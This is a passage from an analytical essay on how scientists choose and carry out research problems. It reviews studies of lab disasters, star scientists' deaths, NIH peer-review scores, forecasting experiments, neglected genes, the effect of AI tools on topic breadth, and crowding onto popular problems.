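*The European research elite* (2025), however, found that institutional factors did little to predict which academics in 11 countries would be among the most productive. The study suggests that this may support the old "sacred spark" theory, which holds that some people have an inner drive towards research wherever they work. Drive differs from both taste and technical skill, because people who work longer hours can get more done without being better at either.

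### Losing colleagues and losing equipment

Good universities tend to attract good scientists and buy good equipment, so it is hard to tell which makes them productive. Wars, fires and floods sometimes take away one and leave the other, which can help researchers separate their effects.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effects of losing scientists and losing facilities on university science departments in Germany and Austria. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombs later destroyed facilities, hitting university buildings largely at random. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and output later recovered. Waldinger also found that dismissing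 star scientists caused much larger losses.

Part of the difference may be arithmetic. A dismissed scientist no longer writes papers for the department, so its output would fall even if the scientist were ordinary. Equal percentages also don't mean equal costs, and a university deciding how to spend its money would want to know how much it would gain by spending the price of a laboratory on scientists instead. Many fields also depend on expensive equipment far more now than they did in the 1940s.

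Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, found that losing laboratory equipment or materials can have a lasting effect on scientists' output. They studied 102 fires, floods, attacks and other events that caused such losses between 1980 and 2012, excluding those with casualties among scientists. They matched each of the 244 scientists who ran the affected laboratories with a similar scientist elsewhere. After the losses, the affected laboratory heads published about 16 per cent fewer papers than their matches, or 18 per cent fewer when papers are weighted by their journals' citation rates. On average, their output showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later.

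The damage depended on what kind of equipment the laboratory lost. When laboratories lost generic equipment that a supplier could replace, output dipped for about two years, and the average loss over the whole period was about 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. But when laboratory heads lost instruments, animal strains or other materials that they had developed themselves, their weighted output fell by about 24 per cent. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2002 destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. The difference between replaceable and custom-made equipment helps to reconcile the two studies, since bombed departments could rebuild and re-equip. A department can also recover by hiring new people, which an individual scientist cannot do.

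The laboratory heads kept their knowledge and their taste, so these losses are good evidence that taste alone is not enough. Their best work suffered most, with the number of papers they published in the most-cited 5 per cent falling by about 28 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for papers in the bottom half. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also checked whether the heads had lost motivation or standing. The heads published as many papers as before as first author, who is usually the person who did most of the work. The fall came in papers on which they were a middle author or the last author, who is usually the person who provides the laboratory. Other scientists cited their earlier papers as often as before.

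Still, a self-made instrument or a stock of mutant flies comes from years of decisions about what to build or breed, and it influences what its owner studies next as well as helping to carry out the work. When laboratories lost specialised equipment, weighted output fell by about 33 per cent for heads of newer laboratories and about 16 per cent for heads of older ones. The heads of older laboratories were also the most likely to move to new topics. One said the storm that hit the laboratory had left them free to pursue "what is interesting to me now". Some of these scientists had probably stayed with worn-out topics because their equipment suited those topics and changing direction is difficult.

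These breakdowns are less certain than the overall decline. The head of an older laboratory may also have more experience or better access to money, and most laboratories that lost specialised equipment lost generic equipment too. Among the oldest third of laboratories, heads who lost only off-the-shelf equipment later published over 60 per cent more than their matched counterparts, by the same weighted measure, perhaps because insurance or their university paid for modern replacements. This result is suggestive, but it rests on at most a few dozen laboratories.

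### What collaborators lose when a star dies

Some scientists lose an eminent colleague but keep their own laboratories. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. It tracked their co-authors on medical school faculties (5,267 pairs of star and co-author) and compared them with similar co-authors of stars who lived. After a star's death, the co-authors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 5 to 8 per cent. The decline became clear after three or four years and did not reverse.

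Azoulay and colleagues then looked at which co-authors lost most, to work out what the stars had been providing. If the stars had provided a skill that joint projects needed, their closest and most recent collaborators should have suffered most. These collaborators did slightly worse, but the differences could have been due to chance. If the stars had provided access to money, losses should have been larger when the star had ties to the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health, but they were not. The subject of the work mattered more. Co-authors whose research topics were closest to the star's lost about 12 per cent. Losses were also larger after the death of a heavily cited star, but not after the death of a heavily funded one, and working at the same institution made no difference.

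Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, though they call their case circumstantial. Several comparisons are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect, and the team could not rule out that stars had helped their co-authors by influencing journal editors. People who work on the same topic also share methods, samples and know-how, so even if the loss was mainly intellectual, it may have included much more than advice on what to work on.

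The death of a leading scientist can reduce collaborators' output without harming science overall. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the subfields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published less in those subfields, but everyone else published more. An earlier version of the study, quoted by the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, put the increase at 8 per cent on average. The newcomers came from other fields, drew on different literature, and wrote papers that were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

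Outsiders probably stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure in that person's own area, since the stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. If so, a star's taste can limit what other people try and delay some good ideas. The effect could be quite different in other sciences. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending the finding to pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or to particle physics, where a whole field may work as a few enormous teams.

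### Taste, skill and connections leave together

When a scientist dies or loses a job, colleagues lose that person's taste, technical skill and connections all at once. Suppose a department of ten scientists produces 13 useful results a year, and output falls to 9 when its star leaves. At least three explanations fit:

- Everyone ran 20 experiments a year, but the star had a hit rate of 20 per cent and the others 5 per cent.
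- Everyone had a hit rate of 5 per cent, but the star ran 80 experiments a year and the others 20.
- The star produced one result a year, but also brought in enough money and materials for the other nine to produce 12 between them instead of 9.

In the first case, the department needs another good judge of experiments. In the second, it could manage with more assistants or faster equipment, and in the third, with a larger budget. Waldinger's results are good evidence that those departments suffered more from losing a tenth of their scientists than from losing a tenth of their facilities, but because scientists also do much of the execution, the results are not evidence that selection matters more than execution.

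The evidence for execution is more direct. When disasters destroyed laboratories' equipment or materials, output fell even though the same person stayed in charge. None of these studies looked at laboratories that kept their team and equipment and changed only the person who chooses the projects. The closest case is scientists whose star co-author died, since they kept their laboratories and seem to have lost mainly a source of ideas. But their loss of 5 to 8 per cent isn't fairly comparable with the 24 per cent loss that followed the destruction of specialised equipment, because most scientists have many colleagues, and losing one is a much smaller change than losing strains that took 14 years to breed.

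## Can experts tell which ideas will work before they are tried?

Career records can't isolate taste, so a more direct method is to collect experts' judgements before the work begins and compare them with the results. Funding agencies have collected such judgements for decades by asking experts to score thousands of research proposals every year. Economists and psychologists have also asked scientists to forecast the results of specific experiments, which is a narrower task with clearer right answers.

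### Review scores and what grants produce

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ranks proposals by percentile, with 0 the best. In the largest test of these scores, described in Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) counted the papers, citations and patents that followed from more than 100,000 projects the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with better scores produced more of all three, even among grants from the same year and review panel whose lead scientists had similar records, so the scores reflected more than those records. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact papers and 14 per cent fewer patents.

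Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. In a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only 54 per cent of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 per cent earned no citations.

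The two results are closer than they sound. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations and the median grant 116, so citations must vary very widely between grants. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a drop of 15 per cent is about 0.12 of a standard deviation, so the correlation is about 0.12. Clancy thinks the remaining disagreement arises mostly because one analysis uses logarithms and the other uses raw counts. He prefers logarithms for such uneven data, but adds that the scores don't look very informative in either analysis.

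A correlation this weak can still matter to an agency that funds thousands of projects. Fang and colleagues estimated that each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, so grants scored at 5 received about 96 more on average than grants scored at 15. They warn that part of this difference may be an artefact, because citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 and newer grants tend to have better scores. Li and Agha avoid this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

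In both analyses, scores predict success most clearly among the very best-scored proposals. Fang and colleagues found that grants scored at 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, while no score from 3 to 20 stood out from its neighbours. However, there were only about 5,000 grants at each score, too few to detect a difference of ten citations. In Li and Agha's data, a proposal at the very top was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to lead to a paper in the most-cited 0.1 per cent. If a few projects produce most of the value, some ability to pick out the best proposals is the most useful skill reviewers can have.

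### Restricted range, noisy outcomes and the effect of money

Any correlation between review scores and outcomes among funded proposals understates how well reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones, because they have already rejected most of the bad ones (an effect known as restriction of range). If scores and outcomes across all applications followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.19, the correlation within the top-scoring fifth would be 0.09. Fang and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a correlation of about 0.19 across all applications, assuming that reviewers are equally good at judging proposals at every level.

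The relevant number depends on the decision. The lower one applies to an agency that can fund only a tenth of its applications, because it has to choose among proposals that nearly all look good. Fang and colleagues suggest picking the top 20 per cent by review and then holding a lottery among them. On their estimates, funding the better-scoring half of that group would yield about 48 more citations per grant than funding a random half. Whether that gain justifies the fine scoring depends on how much of reviewers' time the scoring takes.

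Citations are also a noisy measure of scientific value, which lowers the correlation further. If citations correlated with true value at 0.5, and their errors were unrelated to the reviewers' errors, the reviewers' correlation of 0.19 with citations would imply a correlation of about 0.37 with true value. Nobody knows the real figure, and the errors may well be related. If reviewers and later authors follow the same fashions, citations overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

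Including rejected proposals avoids the problem of restricted range, but funding then distorts the comparison. Even if an agency awarded grants by lottery, the winners would probably publish more than the losers, because they could hire people and buy equipment. A 2009 stimulus law allowed a fairer comparison by giving the NIH extra money for projects it would normally have turned down. Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, compared these projects with regular ones. According to Clancy's summary, the regular projects produced 13 per cent more papers, and 7 per cent of those projects led to a paper in the most-cited group, compared with 4 per cent of the stimulus projects. Both groups had funding, so money explains less of the difference than in a comparison with rejected proposals. The gap is modest given that the regular group included the proposals reviewers liked best.

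### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers who disagree about a proposal can't all be right. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications under NIH procedures and found no agreement about their quality. An application's rating seemed to depend more on who read it than on what was in it.

Restriction of range affects this finding too, because all 25 applications had won funding in real life (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021, *When zero may not be zero*). The uncertainty was also large, and the data were consistent with a reliability (the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals) of up to 0.14. If a single reviewer's scores had a reliability of 0.3 across all applications, and an agency could pick out exactly the best 18 per cent, reliability among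 those would fall to about 0.08. Erosheva and colleagues got estimates above 0.6 when they analysed two sets of reviews covering the full range of applications.

Individual reviewers still agree poorly with one another. The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. For three of them, the reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam would need 14. Most of the disagreement was specific to an application or unexplained, and hardly any came from reviewers who consistently differed from the others.

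We can also use these figures to estimate how much an agency gains by averaging reviewers' scores. If reliability is 0.2 and one reviewer's score correlates with the outcome at 0.15, the average of five reviewers' scores should correlate at 0.25. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the correlation would reach only about 0.34, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between reviewers.

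Reviewers can come to agree through discussion without becoming more accurate. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports that agreement within each panel rose from 0.08 to 0.67 after discussion, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between panels discussing the same applications was slightly below zero. Members had apparently persuaded one another, and a different panel would have reached a different consensus.

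Expertise hasn't helped reviewers agree either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists in an application's subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, an earlier analysis, found much the same pattern whether reviewers had higher or lower expertise. Pairs of reviewers agreed that a weak application was not worth funding 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but agreed on the top applications only 33 to 35 per cent of the time. Part of that gap is due to chance, since reviewers rate most applications below the funding line and two of them will often do so for the same application.

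Even when reviewers disagree, one of them may be an excellent judge and the others wrong. If an agency can find such reviewers, it might do better to let them decide than to average their opinions with everyone else's.

### Editors and programme managers

Journal editors have this kind of discretion. In *Can taste beat peer review?*, Clancy describes a study by the economists David Card and Stefano DellaVigna (2020) of nearly 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Economists usually post drafts online, so Card and DellaVigna could count citations even for papers the journals rejected. Papers with better referee reports earned more citations. But among papers with similar reports, those the editor invited for revision earned many more citations than those the editor turned down.

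Publication in a famous journal itself brings citations, so Card and DellaVigna estimated that effect using differences in how strict editors were. That effect explained at most half of the gap, so the editors seem to have noticed something the referees' recommendations left out. But the editors had read the referees' reports as well as the papers, so the result is that editors with referees do better than referees alone. They were also judging finished papers, whose results they could see.

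ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy technology, provides a closer test of idea selection. It hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms and lets them overrule outside reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Of the completed projects, 55 per cent had average scores too low to have won funding if proposals had simply been ranked by score. The directors still gave the reviews some weight, since choosing without regard to scores would have put that share closer to 69 per cent. Among proposals with the same average score, they preferred those that divided the reviewers. An enthusiastic review improved a proposal's chances, while a hostile one had little effect.

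The low-scoring projects did as well as the others on early measures such as papers, patents and follow-on investment. This is encouraging for the directors, but the sample of 165 projects was too small to detect a correlation of 0.09 between scores and results, like the one at the NIH. Nobody knows whether the high-scoring proposals that the directors passed over would have done better, because ARPA-E never funded them. Papers and patents within a few years are also a poor guide to whether a project will transform energy technology, which is the agency's purpose.

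The National Science Foundation tried something similar with small exploratory grants between 1990 and 2006. Its managers awarded about 5,000 grants, worth $284 million in total, without outside review. According to an evaluation that Clancy describes, around 10 per cent of the projects were associated with transformational research. The evaluators relied partly on surveys of the managers and the scientists they had funded, and both groups had reasons to view the grants favourably. A quarter of the recipients said an extremely important reason for applying was that a normal panel would have found their idea too risky, novel or controversial.

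### Forecasting the results of experiments

Forecasting studies compare the numbers that judges predict with the results of an experiment, so citations and the effect of funding don't distort the comparison. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts how hard people would work at alternately pressing two keys under 15 different treatments. Some treatments varied the pay, while others used methods such as giving to charity or comparing workers with one another. The average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts.

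Experts with higher academic rank or more citations were not more accurate, and neither were those who worked in the relevant field. Experts as a group made smaller errors than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. The ranking result matters more for choosing ideas, because someone choosing between experiments needs to know which will do best but often doesn't need to know by how much.

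Experts did worse when they had to compare ideas that other experts had already picked. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman and colleagues, 2021) reports a single trial of 54 programmes for getting people to exercise, run on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. Outside judges, including behavioural scientists, failed to predict which programmes would work best. Scientists had designed all 54, so few were obviously bad and the differences between them were small. Experts who can't rank such programmes may still be able to screen out worse ones.

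Forecasters have done better at predicting replications, in which a new team repeats a published experiment to see whether the result holds. In a replication market, scientists trade shares that pay out if the replication succeeds, so the share price is the group's estimate of the probability that it will. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of which replicated. Market prices predicted 73 per cent of the outcomes correctly and had a correlation of 0.58 with them. Averaged survey answers had almost as high a correlation, 0.56, so most of the benefit seems to come from combining opinions rather than from trading.

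### Whether a result will hold and whether it will matter

Forecasting a replication is easier than choosing a research idea in one important way. The first experiment has already happened, so traders can look at its sample size and the strength of its evidence. Gordon and colleagues found that the original p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, also predicted which findings would replicate. The markets are good evidence that scientists can spot findings that are unlikely to replicate, but a finding can replicate and still be useless.

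Reviewers often concentrate on soundness even when a journal wants important work. Clancy describes a study of 167 articles in the *American Sociological Review* that found no clear relationship between review scores and later citations. Only about 20 per cent of the reviewers' positive comments and 6 per cent of their negative ones concerned the choice of topic. Most of the rest were general impressions, views on the argument's soundness or specific criticisms.

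Researchers may be better judges of which of their own projects will matter. *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2026) asked people who had submitted several papers to a leading AI conference in 2023 to rank them before seeing any reviews. Over the 16 months after the conference opened, the papers that authors ranked first received twice as many citations as those they ranked last. The ratio was about the same for rejected and accepted papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author.

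Authors' advantage over reviewers was much smaller when Su and colleagues tried to predict which papers would be most cited. They used each method to pick a quarter of the submissions, and 31.8 per cent of the authors' favourites became highly cited, compared with 30.7 per cent of those with the best review scores. Chance would give about 25 per cent. Among accepted papers alone, the figure for authors' favourites was only 26.1 per cent. Authors may also promote their favourites more, although the citation gap remained after Su and colleagues excluded self-citations. More importantly, the authors were ranking finished papers that they had thought worth submitting, so they already knew how the experiments had turned out.

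### What these judgements are worth in experiments

The table converts some of these findings into correlations and applies the earlier calculation for a judge who picks one idea from 100.

| Judgement | What it predicts | Approximate correlation | Random tests needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH scores, top fifth of applications | Citations | 0.09 | fewer than 2 |
| NIH scores, adjusted to all applications | Citations | 0.19 | fewer than 2 |
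| AI researchers' rankings of their own papers | Being among the most cited | 0.16 | fewer than 2 |
| Replication market prices | Whether a finding replicates | 0.58 | 8 or 9 |

These conversions are rough. The second row depends on the bell-curve assumption, and the third treats the 31.8 per cent success rate as if it came from two normally distributed scores. If citations are as noisy as in the example above, the adjusted NIH figure would rise to 0.37 and be equivalent to three or four tests. The replication markets' figure overstates their practical value. When half of all findings replicate, a laboratory that tests two or three at random will probably find one that does.

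Weak foresight is worth more when successes are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 ideas with one success per 1,000, a judge at 0.2 was worth consulting if testing an idea cost more than about 170 times as much as reviewing it. ARPA-E's average award was about $2.4 million, so on those odds, a review would be worthwhile if it cost less than about $14,000. This doesn't count the time 10,000 applicants would spend writing proposals.

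## Do scientists as a group choose their problems badly?

Reviewers and editors judge one proposal or paper at a time, but scientific progress also depends on how thousands of separate choices add up. If many teams pick the same problem because it is the best one available, other good problems may get no attention, even though each team has chosen sensibly. Science could then gain a lot from a better distribution of teams across problems, even if no scientist got better at judging which problems are good.

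### A network of chemicals

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues tried to measure how well biomedical scientists' choices of problem serve the field as a whole. They drew a network in which each node is a chemical and each link joins two chemicals that appear together in a paper or patent. A new link counts as a discovery. In the model, chemicals with more links are more important, and chemicals that are further apart are harder to connect.

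In this model, a research strategy is a rule for choosing which pair of chemicals to test next. Rzhetsky and colleagues described strategies with five parameters, such as the preference for well-connected chemicals, and inferred the typical strategy from about 30 years of publications. They then used a supercomputer to try thousands of alternatives on a sample of the network. They measured efficiency by how many experiments a strategy needed to find a given share of the links now known, as Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*.

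Scientists mostly worked close to important, well-studied chemicals, and they became more cautious over time. Staying close to such chemicals is efficient in a young field, where many nearby pairs of chemicals turn out to be connected. In a mature field, the most efficient strategies involved taking more risks as the easy links ran out. Ball describes the conservative choices as generally far from optimal.

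Rzhetsky and colleagues also found that publishing failed experiments would speed up discovery. Publishing them matters more as a field matures. Suppose a field has 1,000 pairs to test for links, almost none of them really linked, and teams pick pairs at random without hearing about each other's failures. They need about 690 experiments to test half of the pairs and 2,300 to test 90 per cent. If they published every failure, they would need 500 and 900.

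The model's main weakness is that it counts every link equally. Working out how a known drug acts can be very useful, as Ball points out, but it adds nothing to the network. If cautious research finds 10 links per 100 experiments and risky research finds 15, risky research looks 50 per cent better. But it is worse if the average cautious discovery is worth more than 1.5 times the average risky one.

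The limited evidence suggests that the undervalued links are the risky ones. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes a companion study in which papers that added new links received more citations on average than papers that repeated old ones, though their citations also varied more. Winners of major prizes added new links much more often than other scientists did. But the citation comparison covers only published papers, and risky projects that failed probably never became papers.

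The comparison with ideal strategies has two further problems. Rzhetsky and colleagues identified the best strategies using a network that scientists had already uncovered, which nobody choosing experiments in 1980 could have done. The literature also doesn't distinguish links that nobody tested from those that were tested and found to be false. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* finds that scientists publish only a small percentage of the possible connections between known facts, and lists lack of resources, lack of interest and negative results as possible reasons. The model is therefore better evidence that mature fields are too cautious than of how much their caution slows discovery.

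### Why most genes get little attention

Research on human genes allows a more direct test, because there is a complete list of what scientists could have studied. About 5 per cent of protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of genes to try to predict how many papers had been published on each one. These features included the gene's length, how much RNA different tissues make from it, and the electrical charge of its protein.

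The team trained a model on 90 per cent of the genes and tested it on the rest. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the actual number of papers on each gene, and using only 15 of the features gave 0.61. Researchers had suspected that all 15 affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. For instance, a protein that cells make in large amounts is easier to detect.

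A rank correlation of 0.64 means that the features account for about 41 per cent of the variation in genes' ranks. Adding the years in which scientists first reported on related genes in other species, such as mice, flies and yeast, raised the correlation to 0.81, or about 66 per cent. Both percentages reflect more than tractability. One of the 15 features, how badly mutations in the gene affect people, is also a sign of the gene's importance, and the dates of earlier work on other species partly reflect what interested scientists at the time. Even so, how easy genes once were to study seems to explain a large part of the pattern.

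What scientists were able to carry out shaped which genes they chose to study, and the effect persisted after better tools arrived. Genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16 per cent of all genes but accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help a laboratory design experiments for 83 per cent of the genes that had never been the subject of a full publication. They estimated that studying every gene adequately would take at least another five decades at the current pace.

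Scientists have some reason to favor the popular genes. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a disease or trait, but they received 13 times as much attention. Predictions of NIH spending based on a gene's features and the history of research on related genes had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending, and adding 3,176 features describing known links to disease raised it only to 0.73. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, yet nobody followed it up in detail until shortly before the study.

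Neglected genes often turn up as hits in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once. A later paper, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, finds that scientists shift their focus to familiar genes when they summarise and write up the results, and that the focus stays there in later studies. A failure to detect the neglected genes can't explain this shift, because the experiments have already found them. Scientists may still lack the antibodies or background knowledge they would need for the next experiment, and Stoeger and colleagues warn that working on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at risk.

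Drug developers have the same habit. *The clinical trials puzzle* reports that they keep returning to proteins that others have already targeted and test only about 21 new ones a year. One protein was a target for 175 drugs, 17 per cent of the total.

### What it costs to change direction

One reason scientists don't simply move to the many promising genes available is that moving is very expensive. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH data to study how scientists respond to targeted grants, which offer money for work on a specified topic. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation takes four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million. Myers calls a change of this size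 "a qualitatively small difference" in topic.

Targeted funding can still be worthwhile despite these costs. In the published version, Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra expense. An agency can also get more work on a neglected topic by funding scientists whose research is already close to it.

Scientists who do move to new topics tend to have less success. A 2025 *Nature* paper by Ryan Hill and co-authors described a "pivot penalty", in which new work tends to have less impact the further it is from the researchers' past topics. This may be because their knowledge, equipment and research taste are specialised, so moving makes them worse at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Or the work may be just as good, but readers in the new field don't know the author. Scientists may also be more likely to move when their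 old work is going badly. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an independent review of an earlier draft, raises the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences as alternative explanations, and says the draft did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough.

The penalty is an average, and some moves turn out very well. For example, the outsiders who entered subfields after a star scientist died wrote a disproportionate share of the highly cited papers.

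If the penalty mostly reflects lost skill, scientists have good reason to stay with their current topics, and science is less inefficient than the chemical network model suggests. That model counts experiments but not the effort of retraining the scientists who run them. It may be easier to steer new doctoral students towards neglected topics than to persuade established scientists to move, but students usually learn from established scientists and join their projects.

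### Races between structural biology teams

Scientists may also crowd together because they can all see which problems are promising. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in the public Protein Data Bank. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 of these structures to study competition. It estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations over three years from facts scientists knew before starting, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and how many papers already mentioned the protein.

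Hill and Stein's predictions explained about 18 per cent of the variation in citation rank, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.42. This is more than twice the adjusted figure of 0.19 for NIH reviewers, even though their formula uses no expert judgement. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because Hill and Stein calculated the 18 per cent on the same structures they used to fit it. Popular proteins also get citations partly because many people work on them. Still, some promising problems are fairly easy to recognise in advance.

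When scientists recognise that a problem is important, they tend to rush it and do worse work. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 60 per cent more likely to involve a race between teams, and scientists finished them more than two months faster. The quality of the work was also about 0.7 standard deviations lower, on measures such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

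Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which have less reason to race. These groups receive public money to deposit a wide variety of structures, and only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 per cent of other teams' structures. Quality fell less as potential rose in these groups, which suggests that competition causes much of the decline. In a survey experiment Hill and Stein ran in several fields, researchers said they would work faster and do fewer checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

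Other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, but it would have been cheaper for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, enough to pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 experiments at their figure of $120,000 per structure.

Rewards for scientists therefore affect both which problems they choose and how they carry out the work. If a funding agency got better at identifying promising problems and published a list of them, more teams might rush to solve the same ones. The agency would probably gain more by also giving some teams enough time and security to do the work properly.

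### AI tools and narrower topics

AI tools can make research easier to carry out, and they may also influence what scientists choose to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025, and found signs of AI use in about 311,000 of them, or 0.75 per cent. Most of that period predates chatbots, so the typical tool found patterns in data rather than proposing ideas.

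Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used AI became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner.

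To measure the range of topics, the team used a language model to place each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar subjects are close together. They sampled papers with and without AI and compared how much of the space each sample spanned. The AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less, and the pattern held in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. The popularity, original impact and funding of a topic had almost nothing to do with how much AI work it attracted, while the availability of data mattered much more.

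As with the neglected genes, scientists seem to be choosing problems that suit their tools. However, the 4.63 per cent figure doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. Adding a narrow group of papers to the literature can't reduce its total range. Science would narrow only if AI drew people away from other topics, and comparing two sets of papers doesn't show what AI users would otherwise have studied. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, might also look more alike than papers in general.

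Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers citing the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many scientists are working separately around a few popular results, which could mean more duplicated work. James Evans, a co-author of both this study and the chemical network model, had already suggested in *A crowded frontier* that the rapid spread of new results leads scientists to consider the same combinations of ideas.

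### When crowding makes sense

Crowding is sometimes a good use of scientists' time. Many teams may work on a topic because they have all learned that it is tractable, and they may together judge topics better than an outsider who knows which ones are neglected. He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found evidence of both good and bad choices in three decades of discoveries about how yeast genes and proteins interact. Scientists tended to study important subjects earlier, but they also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation.

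Having several teams work on one problem also raises the chance that at least one will solve it. If each team has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, that chance is 51 per cent with two teams and 76 per cent with four. Each extra team adds less than the one before, which limits how many are worth having.

Suppose one popular problem is worth three units and many ordinary problems are worth one unit each. Every team has a 30 per cent chance of solving the problem it chooses, so a team working alone on an ordinary problem produces 0.30 units on average. If more than one team solves the popular problem, only the first gets credit, and each is equally likely to be first.

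| Teams on the popular problem | Chance that someone solves it | Value added by the last team | Expected credit for each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 96% | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 97% | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Total output is highest with four teams on the popular problem, because a fifth would add more by working on something else. But a fifth team can expect 0.50 units of credit on the popular problem and only 0.30 elsewhere, so it joins, and others do the same until there are nine. If there are ten teams in all, they then produce about 3.2 units instead of 4.1, a loss of more than a fifth, even though every team knows all the odds and has chosen what is best for itself.

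In real races, the losers also get some credit. In structural biology, teams that lost a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, according to Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023). Credit for coming second draws more teams to popular problems. In the example above, all ten teams would choose the popular problem if every successful team got full credit. But credit for coming second also reduces the pressure to rush, and a second team's result can confirm or correct the first. The example leaves out the value of this confirmation, which could justify more than four teams.

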